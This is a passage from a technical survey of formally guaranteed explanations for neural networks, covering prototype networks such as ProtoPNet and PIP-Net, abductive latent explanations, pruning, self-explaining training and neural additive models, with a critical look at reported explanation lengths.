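During training, the program pulls patches towards prototypes of their own species and pushes them away from the others. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same species, so that every prototype can be shown as a picture. Finally, it adjusts the weights of the linear layer, pushing those that connect a prototype to other species towards zero. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the trained network matched the head to a stored woodpecker head with a similarity of 6.499, and the wing to a stored wing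 with a similarity of 4.392. Adding prototypes reduced accuracy on the birds by at most 3.5 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues call the network interpretable because its reasoning process is "transparent". The comparisons it shows are the ones it used to reach the decision, whereas a method such as LIME fits an explanation afterwards. But 2,000 comparisons are too many to read, so the usual explanation shows only the best matches. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond $L_2$*, note that the number shown is fixed in advance, in practice at the number of prototypes per class.

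### Why the best match is not enough

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* shows the problem with an invented network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins. It has five prototypes. (The names are there to help the reader, since a real network supplies only pictures.)

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
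| Neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor scores 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the royal penguin 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network chooses "royal penguin". An explanation that shows only the best match is "royal beak, 8", which sounds convincing and also implies that no other activation is above 8.

Suppose another image has activations of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. The royal beak is still the best match, with the same value, so the same explanation applies. But the emperor penguin now scores 137 and the royal penguin 115, so the network chooses "emperor penguin", which shows that the royal beak alone doesn't guarantee the decision.

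Adding the second-best match solves this. If the explanation is "royal beak, 8, and neck patch, 3", the other three activations can be at most 3. The worst case for the royal penguin is an emperor beak of 3, a black back of 3 and no yellow crests. The emperor then scores 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 and the royal penguin 15 + 80 = 95, so the decision holds. The explanation needs the neck patch, even though it is evidence for the emperor, because its low value limits every activation further down the list.

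### Abductive latent explanations

The CEA List researchers call such a list an abductive latent explanation. "Latent" refers to the network's internal vectors. Write $f(x)$ for the vectors that the encoder computes from an image $x$, and $\varphi_E$ for the condition that a list $E$ places on them. The list is an abductive latent explanation of the decision on $v$ if $v$ itself meets the condition and

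$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\ \varphi_E(f(x), f(v)) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v).$$

This is the definition of a sufficient explanation, with facts about the network's internal state in place of pixel values. It has no perturbation region, so the guarantee covers every image that meets the condition, even one that looks nothing like the original, whereas the pixel explanations of VeriX+ cover only small changes in brightness. This wider guarantee may account for part of the difference in length between the two kinds of explanation.

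The change also makes the computation much easier. The encoder contains nearly all of the network's layers, but a program only runs it once to obtain the vectors and never has to verify it. Only the prototype comparisons and one weighted sum remain. The researchers could therefore explain decisions of standard deep networks for photographs without calling a verifier.

### Limiting the comparisons left out

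An explanation gives exact values for the comparisons it lists. To guarantee the decision, a program also needs upper and lower limits on the values of all the other comparisons. The researchers tried three ways of computing these limits.

The simplest explanation, called top-k, is the one in the penguin example. It lists the $k$ prototypes with the highest activations. Every other activation must then lie between 0 and the lowest activation among those $k$.

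The other two methods use the fact that patches and prototypes are points in the same space. Their items are pairs, each of which gives the similarity between one patch and one prototype. The similarity determines the distance, and the distances between prototypes are known in advance. For a patch $z$ and prototypes $p$ and $q$, the triangle inequality gives

$$|d(z,p) - d(p,q)| \ \le\ d(z,q) \ \le\ d(z,p) + d(p,q).$$

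Suppose a patch is at distance 1 from the royal beak prototype, which is at distance 5 from the emperor beak prototype. The patch must then be at a distance between 4 and 6 from the emperor beak prototype, so its similarity to that prototype is between about 0.03 and 0.06. A single patch-prototype pair limits the patch's similarity to every other prototype in this way.

The third method combines several distances. If a patch is at distance $r_1$ from one prototype, it lies on a sphere of that radius around it. A second distance $r_2$ puts it on a second sphere, and the patch must be where the two spheres meet. The program encloses this intersection in the smallest possible ball, whose radius is

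$$r_3 = \frac{2}{d}\sqrt{s(s-d)(s-r_1)(s-r_2)}, \qquad s = \tfrac{1}{2}(d + r_1 + r_2),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two prototypes. With $r_1 = 3$, $r_2 = 4$ and $d = 5$, the radius is 2.4, smaller than either sphere's. A third pair shrinks the ball again or leaves it the same size.

A smaller ball doesn't always give tighter limits. In this example, if another prototype is only 0.1 from the first, the triangle inequality puts its distance from the patch between 2.9 and 3.1. The centre of the ball is 1.8 from the first prototype, so the ball allows any distance from 0 to at least 4.1. A program could compute limits both ways and use the tighter ones, but the researchers tested the methods separately.

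With either geometric method, the explanation needs at least one pair for each patch, because a patch without a pair could be anywhere in the space and so could match any prototype perfectly.

### Checking and shortening the list

Once every activation $a_j$ has a lower limit $l_j$ and an upper limit $u_j$, the program takes the rival classes one at a time and works out the worst case for each. Let $c$ be the predicted class, $k$ the rival, and $w_{jk}$ the weight of prototype $j$ for class $k$. The rival's lead is largest when

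$$a_j = \begin{cases} u_j & \text{if } w_{jk} \ge w_{jc}, \\ l_j & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The program gives prototypes that favour the rival their highest possible activation and those that favour the predicted class their lowest. If the rival still can't overtake the predicted class, the program rules it out. When it has ruled out every rival, the list is an abductive latent explanation. With only the royal beak listed, the emperor gets 216 points in the worst case and the predicted class gets 120, so the check fails. Adding the neck patch changes the scores to 81 for the emperor and 95 for the predicted class, so the check succeeds.

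For top-k, the program adds prototypes in order of activation until the check succeeds. The geometric methods have a forward and a backward pass. The forward pass adds pairs, starting with the closest patch and prototype, and repeats the check after each addition. One variant takes the patches in turn, so that no patch gets too many pairs while others have none. The backward pass then shortens the list by applying the deletion procedure to pairs instead of pixels.

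### How long the explanations are

The researchers trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, with ten prototypes per class. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The table gives the average number of prototypes in a top-k explanation and the average number of pairs in an explanation that uses the triangle inequality. For every collection except CIFAR-10, the average number of pairs was calculated from a sample of five images per class. The sample for digits included no wrong decisions.

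| Images | Patches | Prototypes | Top-k, all | Top-k, correct | Top-k, wrong | Triangle, correct | Triangle, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | – | 6.2 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 | 276.7 | 394.3 |
| Flowers | 16 | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 | 394.8 | 973.5 |
| Cats and dogs | 49 | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 | 748.9 | 18,130 |
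| Cars | 49 | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992.1 | 31,633.6 |
| Birds | 49 | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 | 670.9 | 98,000 |

With top-k, explanations averaged fewer than ten prototypes only for the digits. For birds, the average was 239. With the triangle inequality, explaining a correct decision on a bird took 671 pairs, and explaining a wrong one took all 98,000. Wrong decisions had longer explanations, as they did with pixels. Only about a tenth of the sampled birds were misclassified, but they raised the overall average for the triangle method to 10,653 pairs.

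Intersecting spheres gave longer explanations than the triangle inequality on the three datasets for which the program finished: 20.2 pairs against 8.7 on CIFAR-10, 673 against 323 on CIFAR-100, and 675 against 6.2 on digits. On the other four datasets, the program exceeded the two-day limit.

These counts can exceed the number of pixels because an explanation may have to describe each patch, though large, by many separate comparisons with prototypes. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, but 49 patches and 2,000 prototypes make 98,000 possible pairs.

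Counts of prototypes and counts of pairs are hard to compare. The researchers multiply the top-k figures by the number of patches, because "the best match for this prototype is 3" also implies that none of the 49 patches has a similarity above 3. This turns 239 prototypes into more than 11,700 items, and by that count the triangle inequality gives far shorter explanations for correct decisions. But a person reading a top-k list sees 239 lines, each with one prototype and its best match, so the unadjusted count better reflects the effort of reading it.

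Two entries in the table need caution. The paper states that explaining wrong decisions on flowers also required every pair, which would be 16,320, but the table gives an average of 973.5. The 6.2 pairs for digits are also hard to reconcile with the 16 patches, since Soria and colleagues confirm in *Beyond $L_2$* that the geometric methods need at least one pair per patch.

The group has measured ProtoPNet on the same birds three times. *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, a workshop paper by Soria, Chihani and colleagues, reports an average of 427 prototypes with top-k for a network that was right 68 per cent of the time. The network in the table was right 84 per cent of the time and needed 239. In *Beyond $L_2$*, a third network with almost the same accuracy as the second needed 314 prototypes (1 second on average), 1,950 pairs with the triangle inequality (about 3.6 minutes) or 1,349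 pairs with intersecting spheres (about 41 minutes). Networks of the same design and similar accuracy can differ noticeably in the length of their explanations, and other designs of prototype network differ even more.

### How much of the length comes from the network

The researchers argue that the length is "not a limitation of our method but rather a key finding" about current prototype networks. The workshop paper suggests that the cause may lie in training, which is supposed to keep prototypes of different classes apart but can produce a "disorganized" space where they overlap. When that happens, no short list can guarantee the decision.

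The digits support this view, because the same method gives short lists for a network that separates its classes well. An invented example shows how overlap makes a list long. Suppose a bird network gives each prototype a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for all others, and a photograph produces these activations:

| Prototypes | Number | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted species, strong matches | 5 | 6 |
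| Other species, two for each | 398 | 3.5 |
| Predicted species, weak matches | 5 | 2 |
| Other species, the rest | 1,592 | 1 |

The predicted species scores 40 and every other species 15, so the decision isn't close. But after the five strong matches, a top-k list guarantees the predicted species only 30 points, while a rival whose ten prototypes could each reach 6 might have 60. The list has to continue through all 398 middling matches. Even then, a rival could have 2 × 3.5 points from its listed prototypes and 8 × 3.5 from the rest, for a total of 35, which is still more than 30. The limit on each unlisted prototype falls to 2 only after the list includes one of the weak matches. The rival can then have at most 23 points, against at least 32 for the predicted species. The explanation has 404 prototypes, nearly all of them from species that the bird doesn't much resemble.

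But in the same example, a different form of list would be much shorter. "The predicted species' ten prototypes have these values, and no other prototype is above 3.5" also guarantees the decision, since a rival species can then score at most 35 against 40. That takes eleven statements instead of 404. Top-k can't produce this list because it can't skip a prototype. Its lists are the smallest possible, as the researchers say, but only among lists that follow the fixed order of activations. They didn't test lists that set a separate limit on the remaining prototypes, so it is unclear how much shorter the explanations of trained networks could be.

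The check also adds length because it allows for combinations of activations that perhaps no image can produce. It sets limits for each prototype separately, and its worst case combines all the extremes as if they were independent. The two CIFAR networks, which have a single patch, show this most clearly. Top-k allows that patch to resemble many prototypes at once, even ones that are far apart in the space. The triangle inequality rules out many of these combinations, cutting the average explanation from 41.4 items to 8.7 on CIFAR-10 and from 897 to 323 on CIFAR-100. These counts are comparable because, with one patch, a prototype and a pair are the same thing. Most of the top-k length for these two networks therefore came from the way the program computed its limits.

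Geometry also gives a reason to doubt that any decision needs 98,000 pairs. Three distances to known landmarks fix a position on a map, as long as the landmarks aren't in a straight line. In the same way, 513 distances fix a vector of 512 numbers, unless the prototypes are arranged in some special way. If the bird network's vectors were no longer than those of Chen and colleagues, 49 × 513 = 25,137 pairs would determine every patch exactly, and therefore the decision, whether right or wrong. Nearly three quarters of the 98,000 pairs, or more, would then be there only because the triangle inequality gives loose bounds.

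The later measurement supports the same conclusion. If the average is 1,950 pairs, at most 2 per cent of the explanations can have contained all 98,000, but the network was wrong on about 16 per cent of the birds. The earlier result for wrong decisions therefore didn't recur, unless the average covers mostly correct ones.

The explanations are therefore minimal only relative to the check, just as FAME's are minimal relative to its verifier. When the backward pass keeps a pair, the check fails without it, but there may be no image that fits the shorter list and gets a different decision. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* also mentions that standard software makes errors when it computes distances, so the program sometimes widens the limits to be safe, which adds to the length.

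So the conclusion about the networks is partly right. Differences between networks under the same method reflect the networks. The absolute numbers show how many items were enough for one kind of list and one check, not how many are necessary. To show that more items are necessary, the researchers would need actual images that meet the conditions of a short list but get a different decision.

### Interpretable by design

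The experiments also challenge the claim that prototype networks are interpretable by design. They show that ProtoPNet's usual explanation, with ten prototypes, doesn't guarantee the decision, and that for birds the method typically needed many more than ten prototypes to guarantee it. The paper goes further than the evidence when it concludes that nearly all of the usual explanations are misleading for the networks tested, meaning that some other input fits the same explanation and gets a different decision. The penguin counterexample is a set of five numbers, and nobody has shown an image that produces it. An average above ten also doesn't mean that nearly every explanation is above ten. For correct decisions on cars the average was 12.3, which a few long lists could produce even if most had fewer than ten prototypes.

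Defenders of ProtoPNet can reply that Chen and colleagues never promised such a guarantee. They describe the network as a "scoring sheet" for each class, and anyone can add up the points and confirm the result. For the birds, however, the complete sheet has 2,000 activations, and the short version that people see leaves out most of the evidence about rival classes. Soria and colleagues at CEA List apply the same standard to their own work. They write in the workshop paper that it would be "dishonest" to call an explanation with hundreds of prototypes interpretable, and that they will choose a sufficient explanation over a short one if they can't have both.

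A shorter list would still not explain what a match means. The workshop paper acknowledges that its explanations assume the encoder represents the image properly. The guarantee concerns distances between vectors, and two vectors can be close even when the patches don't look alike to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that specially designed noise, or even JPEG compression artefacts, can distort ProtoPNet's comparisons. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, made a newer prototype network classify bird species with 85 per cent accuracy using prototypes taken from pictures of cars.

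Prototypes can also repeat one another. Lin (2026) reports in *Diverse by Design* that they tend to converge on the same features and miss other meaningful parts of the object. If several of a bird's ten prototypes show the same wing, the list may use several items for what a reader would count as one observation. Neither the number of items nor the formal check reveals this repetition. The check depends only on the distances, so it would give the same result whatever the prototypes showed.

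## Pruning and training networks so that their explanations are short

ProtoPNet's lists were long partly because of the network itself. A network built or trained differently can have explanations with fewer items and the same guarantee, but those explanations don't describe the original network.

### Sparse output layers

PIP-Net is a prototype network designed so that each class depends on only a few prototypes. It stores no prototype vectors. For each patch of the image, its encoder computes one number per prototype (768 in one common version), and softmax turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1. A prototype's activation is the largest share it gets anywhere in the image. The last layer multiplies the activations by weights, most of which are zero, and adds them up. None of the weights are negative, so a prototype can add evidence for a class but never subtract it (*MedicalPatchNet*,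 2025).

In *Beyond $L_2$*, Soria and colleagues compared PIP-Net with other designs by computing abductive latent explanations, the guaranteed lists of comparisons described in the previous section. TesNet compares vectors by direction instead of distance, ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, and the Gaussian network gives each prototype a spread as well as a position. The table shows the average number of prototypes in a list, with the network's accuracy in brackets. Top-k lists the strongest activations in order.

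| Network and type of list | Birds | Cats and dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, top-k | 314 (83.9%) | 99 (89.3%) | 199 (82.8%) |
| ProtoPool, top-k | 67 (82.5%) | – | – |
| TesNet, top-k | 58 (86.8%) | about 16 (93.2%) | 295 (81.9%) |
| Gaussian, top-k | 95 (81.4%) | 63 (87.5%) | 257 (72.8%) |
| PIP-Net, top-k | 18 (82.7%) | 131 (88.7%) | 135 (80.5%) |
| PIP-Net, sparse weights | about 216 | 30 | 103 |

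PIP-Net had the shortest lists for birds and flowers. Soria and colleagues write that it had the shortest for all three collections, but TesNet's seem to have been shorter for cats and dogs. They contained 4.4 per cent of TesNet's prototypes, or about 16 if it had ten for each of the 37 breeds. TesNet was also the most accurate network on birds and on cats and dogs, so among prototype networks a short list doesn't always mean lower accuracy.

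Some of the lists for birds were much longer than the average of 18 prototypes. The standard deviation was 38, which is possible only if at least one list had more than 90.

The sparse-weights method uses the zeros in the last layer. Suppose PIP-Net classifies a bird as a sparrow, and only three prototypes have a non-zero weight for "sparrow", contributing 4.5, 3.2 and 3 points. Listing these three fixes the sparrow's score at exactly 10.7, because the network multiplies all the other activations by zero.

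The program then works out the most that each rival could score. No activation can exceed 1, so an unlisted prototype contributes at most its weight. Suppose the rivals share no prototypes with the sparrow or with each other:

- A finch with weights of 4, 3 and 2 can reach 9 points, and a thrush with weights of 4 and 4 can reach 8. Both are below 10.7, so the list doesn't have to mention their prototypes.
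- A wren with weights of 6, 5 and 2 could reach 13. The program adds the prototype that lowers this limit most. If the one with weight 6 has an activation of only 0.1, it contributes 0.6 points, and the wren's limit falls to 7.6.

The list is complete with four prototypes if no other species can reach 10.7. If every prototype had some weight for every class, any unlisted prototype could still change the sparrow's score, and one with a negative weight could lower it. With sparse weights, a list for flowers or for cats and dogs took less than a tenth of a second to compute.

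Sparse weights only partly explain the short lists. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) trained a version of ProtoPNet on birds in which 99.3 per cent of the weights were practically zero, the same share as in PIP-Net. But in an average image, 1,348 of ProtoPNet's prototypes had more than a tenth of the strongest activation, compared with 68 of PIP-Net's. A top-k list can stop sooner when the activations fall off quickly, so competition between prototypes probably matters as much as the sparse weights. The results for birds also suggest this, since top-k needed 18 prototypes and the sparse-weights method needed about 216.

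In the table, PIP-Net is 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points less accurate than ProtoPNet, but the gap between PIP-Net and an ordinary network is larger. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) lists results for networks with the same encoder, ConvNeXt-Tiny. The ordinary network classified 88.4 per cent of birds correctly and PIP-Net 84.3 per cent. For dog breeds, the figures were 92.0 and 80.8 per cent.

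### Size relative to the network

Soria and colleagues also report relative size, which is the number of items in an explanation divided by the maximum possible for that type of list. PIP-Net's best lists by this measure are of a third type, made of pairs of a patch and a prototype. The shares at a patch add up to 1, so if a list gives shares of 0.7 and 0.2 for two prototypes, no other prototype can have more than 0.1 there. For flowers, these lists averaged 250 pairs out of more than 100,000, a relative size of 0.2 per cent. The sparse-weights lists had 103 prototypes out of 768, or 13.5 per cent. The lists of pairs are therefore dozens of times smaller in relative size, even though they contain more items.

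The measure can also mislead when both lists are of the same type. For birds, ProtoPool's 67 prototypes are 30.5 per cent of those in its network, while ProtoPNet's 314 are 15.7 per cent of its 2,000. ProtoPNet's lists are almost five times as long, yet the measure makes them look twice as concise. Adding 2,000 prototypes that no class uses to ProtoPNet would halve its percentage without shortening any list.

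Soria and colleagues prefer relative size for comparing architectures because pruning would lower the plain count "mechanically". That is a fair reason if the aim is to measure what share of a network's prototypes a decision depends on, but the plain count is a better measure of how many items a reader has to get through.

### Removing and merging prototypes

Pruning a prototype network means deleting some of its prototypes after training. For ProtoPNet, Chen and colleagues proposed deleting a prototype if too few of the training patches most similar to it come from its own class. Such a prototype may show only sky or leaves.

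Deleting a prototype takes it off every list that included it and removes one way for a rival to gain points in the worst case. But pruning can make a list longer if it deletes evidence for the predicted class. In the sparrow example, deleting the prototype worth 3 points lowers the sparrow's score to 7.7. The wren's limit of 7.6 is still below that, but the finch and the thrush could now overtake the sparrow, so the program has to list at least one prototype for each of them. The list grows from four prototypes to at least five.

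Measured results vary widely. On birds, Schlinge and colleagues found that the rule removed only 108 of 2,000 prototypes on average. Accuracy fell from 70.2 to 69.1 per cent, and active prototypes per image fell from 1,348 to 1,262. On cars, the rule removed about 175 of 1,960 prototypes, and accuracy fell from 82.6 to 81.8 per cent. They infer from the lower accuracy that the deleted prototypes still contributed significantly to decisions, but the drop on birds is smaller than the variation between their training runs. They also found that the pruned network focused on the background about as much as before, so the rule mostly missed the prototypes it was meant to remove.

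Other networks could be pruned more heavily. *ProtoMIL* (2021), which classifies microscope slides, lost about 30 per cent of its prototypes with no noticeable loss of performance on most collections, though one measure fell significantly for colon cancer. *ProtoryNet* (2020), which classifies texts, went from 200 prototypes to 14, and its accuracy stayed at 91.8 per cent. None of these studies computed guaranteed explanations before and after pruning, so the effect on their length remains unmeasured.

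Merging replaces several similar prototypes with one. *ProtoPShare* (2020) merges prototypes of different classes after training. Its theorem states that merging similar prototypes leaves a decision unchanged if the network was confident enough beforehand. ProtoPool learns to share prototypes during training. Schlinge and colleagues gave it 205 prototypes for 200 bird species, compared with ProtoPNet's 2,000.

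The prototypes that remain can be harder to interpret. If one prototype stands for the wings of six species, a match does not show which of the six is in the image. In the comparison by Schlinge and colleagues, ProtoPool's prototypes overlapped with the background more than those of ProtoPNet or PIP-Net. PIP-Net also shares prototypes, and *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that its users often encounter prototypes that "lack conceptual clarity". Janusz and colleagues write that a PIP-Net prototype may not correspond to any patch of a training image. Splitting an unclear prototype could produce two clearer ones, but it would also lengthen the lists.

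Training can make separate pruning unnecessary. Schlinge and colleagues started PIP-Net with 2,048 prototypes, and after training it used 858 for birds and 514 for cars. *ProtoMask* (2025) also found that PIP-Net was the only model tested that reduced the number of prototypes it used. The other models penalised large weights during fine-tuning, which didn't reduce the number.

Pruning a prototype from a network removes its influence on the decision, so a program can prove that a shorter list is enough to guarantee the pruned network's decision. But if someone crosses the wren prototype off the sparrow's list without changing the network, the list no longer rules out a wren.

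A pruned network's explanations also may not hold for the original network, whereas those from the abstraction method of Bassan and colleagues, described earlier, do.

*Logic Explained Networks* (2021) prunes networks to keep the logical formulas that explain their decisions short. Its strictest method gives every neuron a small fixed number of inputs, which greatly reduces what the network can learn. A milder method limits only which input concepts the first layer can use.

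### Training a network to explain itself

A network can also learn to propose a short explanation along with each decision. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) presents a method for this called sufficient subset training. For an input $x$, the network outputs a prediction $h_1(x)$ and a vector $h_2(x)$ that contains a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The features with values of at least 0.5 form the explanation $S$.

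During training, each input passes through the network twice. On the second pass, the features in $S$ keep their values and the program changes the rest. Training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}.$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises the network if its prediction on the altered input differs from its prediction on the original. The third is the sum of the numbers in $h_2(x)$, so it penalises long explanations. Without the third term, the network could satisfy the second by putting every feature in $S$.

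The program can set the other features to a fixed value such as zero, draw them at random, or use an adversarial attack to look for the most harmful changes within a distance $\epsilon$. Bassan and colleagues obtained the following results using attacks with $\epsilon = 0.12$.

| Images | Share of the input in the explanation | Explanations that withstood the attack | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
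|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 |
| Small photographs | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7 |

For an image of a digit, 1.42 per cent is about 11 pixels. The network outputs the explanation with its decision, so the explanation takes almost no extra time, but training takes at least twice as much computation as usual.

Text needed much longer explanations. For film reviews, the network kept 29 per cent of the input when the program replaced the other words with a blank marker, and 50 per cent when it replaced them with random words. Anchors, the sampling program mentioned earlier, kept about 1 per cent of the input on an ordinary network. However, only 40 per cent of its explanations were sufficient with the blank marker, compared with 98 per cent for the self-explaining network.

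The method encourages sufficiency and measures it, but doesn't prove it. On ImageNet, the attack found counterexamples to almost one explanation in five, and the others may have counterexamples that it missed. A verifier could check a proposed set of pixels in a single call, so the method could be combined with verification when the network is small enough.

Even a proof of sufficiency wouldn't show that the chosen pixels are important. Training with attacks teaches the network to keep its decision when almost all the pixels change slightly. If no change of up to 0.12 can alter the decision, every set of pixels is sufficient, including the empty one, and the 11 pixels are an arbitrary choice. When the program trained a digit network with random values instead of attacks, the explanations had only about five pixels, and 99 per cent of these explanations preserved the decision when the rest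 of the image was random. Five pixels reveal little about the shape of a digit, so the network might have learned to use their positions as a code, for example by keeping pixels in one corner for a 3 and in another for a 7. The loss would reward this, because it depends only on whether the prediction stays the same and how many pixels the network keeps.

The length also depends on the settings. With a larger $\xi$, explanations get shorter but fail more often. As $\xi$ approaches zero, they settle at half of the input, which Bassan and colleagues attribute to the threshold of 0.5 and the random starting values. The length of such an explanation is therefore a weaker indication of how widely the evidence is spread than the length of a minimal explanation.

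### Training against small changes

Adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images to make it harder to mislead, can also shorten explanations, although it wasn't designed to. Wu and colleagues compared an ordinary network for recognising digits with an adversarially trained one, using the same program and a perturbation region of 5 per cent for both.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
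|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary digits | 93.76% | 92.85% |
| Accuracy on digits altered to mislead | 23.66% | 82.66% |
| Average explanation, correct decisions on ordinary digits | 177 pixels | 128 pixels |
| Correctly classified ordinary digits that need no explanation | 4% | 52.3% |

The last row shows the largest change. For more than half of the digits, no change within the region could alter the adversarially trained network's decision, so the minimal explanation is empty. The averages exclude these digits. Counting them as zero makes the reduction in the average 64 per cent (from about 170 pixels to 61) instead of 28 per cent.

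The two published averages also cover different images, because adversarial training made many of the easier digits drop out. The 128-pixel average covers only the harder half, so comparing it with the 177-pixel average probably understates the reduction for any given image.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the network has learned which pixels contain the key information and needs to use fewer of them. A simpler reading is that it still uses many pixels, but changing the brightness of one by 5 per cent now affects the score less. In the earlier formula for sums of votes, $|S| \ge m - M/w$, this corresponds to a smaller $w$, the amount by which one feature can lower the score, so more pixels can vary before the decision changes. Explanations for a much wider region would help to distinguish these readings, since a network that had stopped using most pixels would still have short ones.

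### Giving each feature its own network

A neural additive model gives every feature its own small network and adds up their outputs:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a constant, and the model accepts an application if $f(x) \ge 0$. Researchers use these models mainly for tabular data, because a person can plot each $f_i$ as a curve and see how one column affects the result.

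Finding a minimum explanation is extremely hard for neural networks in general, but Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, show that it becomes manageable here. Suppose the model accepts the input $v$. Let $\Delta_i$ be the most that feature $i$ can lower the total if it is free:

$$\Delta_i = f_i(v_i) - \min_{x_i} f_i(x_i).$$

The minimum is over the values that the perturbation region allows. When the features vary independently, their losses add up, so a set $S$ is sufficient exactly when

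$$\sum_{i \notin S} \Delta_i \le f(v).$$

We free the most features by starting with those that have the smallest losses. If an explanation keeps a feature with a small loss and frees one with a larger loss, swapping them lowers the total loss without changing the explanation's length.

The five-feature example is a simple additive model with $\beta_0 = -4$. The application scores 10 points, so $f(v) = 6$, and the losses for a, b, c, d and e are 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Freeing e, d, c and b uses up exactly 6 points and leaves {a}.

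Computing the exact minimum of even a small network can be hard, so the program tightens upper and lower bounds on each loss until it can rank the features. It can do this for all features in parallel, and each query involves a network with only one input. It then finds the cut-off by binary search, which takes about five verifier calls on the whole model for a table with 30 columns.

The table compares the results with those of the deletion procedure run in two orders. It gives the average number of features, with the time in brackets.

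| Data | Minimum explanation | Deletion, fixed order | Deletion, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 (36 s) | 16.6 (635 s) | 16.3 (637 s) |
| Credit | 3.8 (133 s) | 12.4 (474 s) | 3.8 (408 s) |
| Home equity loans | 5.6 (318 s) | 15.6 (146 s) | 9.5 (250 s) |

The new method was faster on two of the three tabular datasets and slower on home equity loans. On the breast cancer data, the deletion procedure's minimal explanations were four times as long as the shortest possible ones, and trying to remove the least sensitive features first barely helped.

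The proofs matter even for models that people can plot. When Bassan and colleagues replaced the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples of each curve, the explanations took a few seconds to compute and were shorter. But only 31 per cent of the explanations for credit and 25 per cent of those for home equity loans were sufficient, because the samples missed peaks and dips in the curves.

### When features interact

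In a purely additive model, the effect of a debt can't depend on the applicant's income. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* studies models whose small networks each take several features, and proves that finding a minimum explanation for them is as hard as for general networks, even if the number of features per small network has a fixed limit. Sorting no longer works because the loss from freeing one feature depends on whether the other features in the same small network are free.

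The paper offers two ways around this. One is to require a stricter guarantee, called strong sufficiency, which must hold even when the free features take different values in different small networks. In the paper's example, three yes/no features have the values 1, 0 and 1, and only the middle one is free. One small network takes the first two features and outputs −2 if the middle feature is 0 and 3 if it is 1. The other takes the last two and outputs 3 if the middle feature is 0 and −2 if it is 1. The total is 1 in both cases, so fixing the first and third features is sufficient. Under strong sufficiency, the middle feature can be 0 for the first network and 1 for the second, which gives a total of −4, so fixing those two features is no longer enough.

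Any explanation that passes the stricter test also has the ordinary guarantee, but it may be longer than necessary. The smallest strongly sufficient explanations were shorter on average than those of the deletion procedure on only four of nine data tables.

The other way is to limit which features interact. If a and b share a small network, and so do b and c, the program treats a, b and c as one group. The groups don't overlap, so their losses add up just as they do in a purely additive model. The program bounds the loss for every subset of each group, and a solver chooses the combination that frees the most features. This gives a true minimum explanation with the ordinary guarantee.

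With this restriction, the explanations were the shortest on average for each of the nine tables. For home equity loans, they contained 21 per cent of the features, compared with 55 and 62 per cent for the two versions of the deletion procedure. For Californian house prices, they were barely shorter, with 15.7 per cent of the features compared with 15.8 per cent for the better version.

The groups have to stay small because a group of four features has 16 subsets and a group of six has 64. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, raising the number of features per small network from two to four and the group size from four to six improved the accuracy score from 0.916 to 0.930. But the larger groups made it much harder for the program to finish.

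### Explaining a different network

The obvious objection to all of these methods is that they explain a different network. Someone who wants to know why a bank's network refused a loan can't learn the reason for certain from a short explanation of its replacement, because the two networks may have different reasons even when they make the same decision.

They may also disagree much more often than the difference in their accuracies suggests, because they can make different mistakes. If two networks differ in accuracy by 1 percentage point, they must give different answers on at least 1 per cent of the test images. Wu and colleagues' two networks for reading digits therefore disagree on at least 9 of every 1,000 ordinary digits. The ordinary network and PIP-Net disagree on the breed in at least 112 of every 1,000 dog photographs.

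One can reply that nobody has to use the original network. A bank that chooses an additive model from the start can explain its actual decisions in a few items, with a guarantee. For this reason, Soria and colleagues recommend that designers use sparse, non-negative output layers. Bassan and colleagues see the main challenge as designing accurate models that allow fast guaranteed explanations.

This reply is strongest for tables, where additive models are already widely used and a minimum explanation takes minutes. It is weaker for photographs, where PIP-Net made noticeably more mistakes than an ordinary network, and the self-explaining network lost nearly 5 points on ImageNet while its explanations still weren't proven. The reply also depends on the bank using the new network to make its decisions. If the bank keeps the old network for decisions and uses the new one only to explain them,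 the guarantee doesn't cover the decisions applicants receive.

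## Short explanations of a network's internal workings: circuits and proofs

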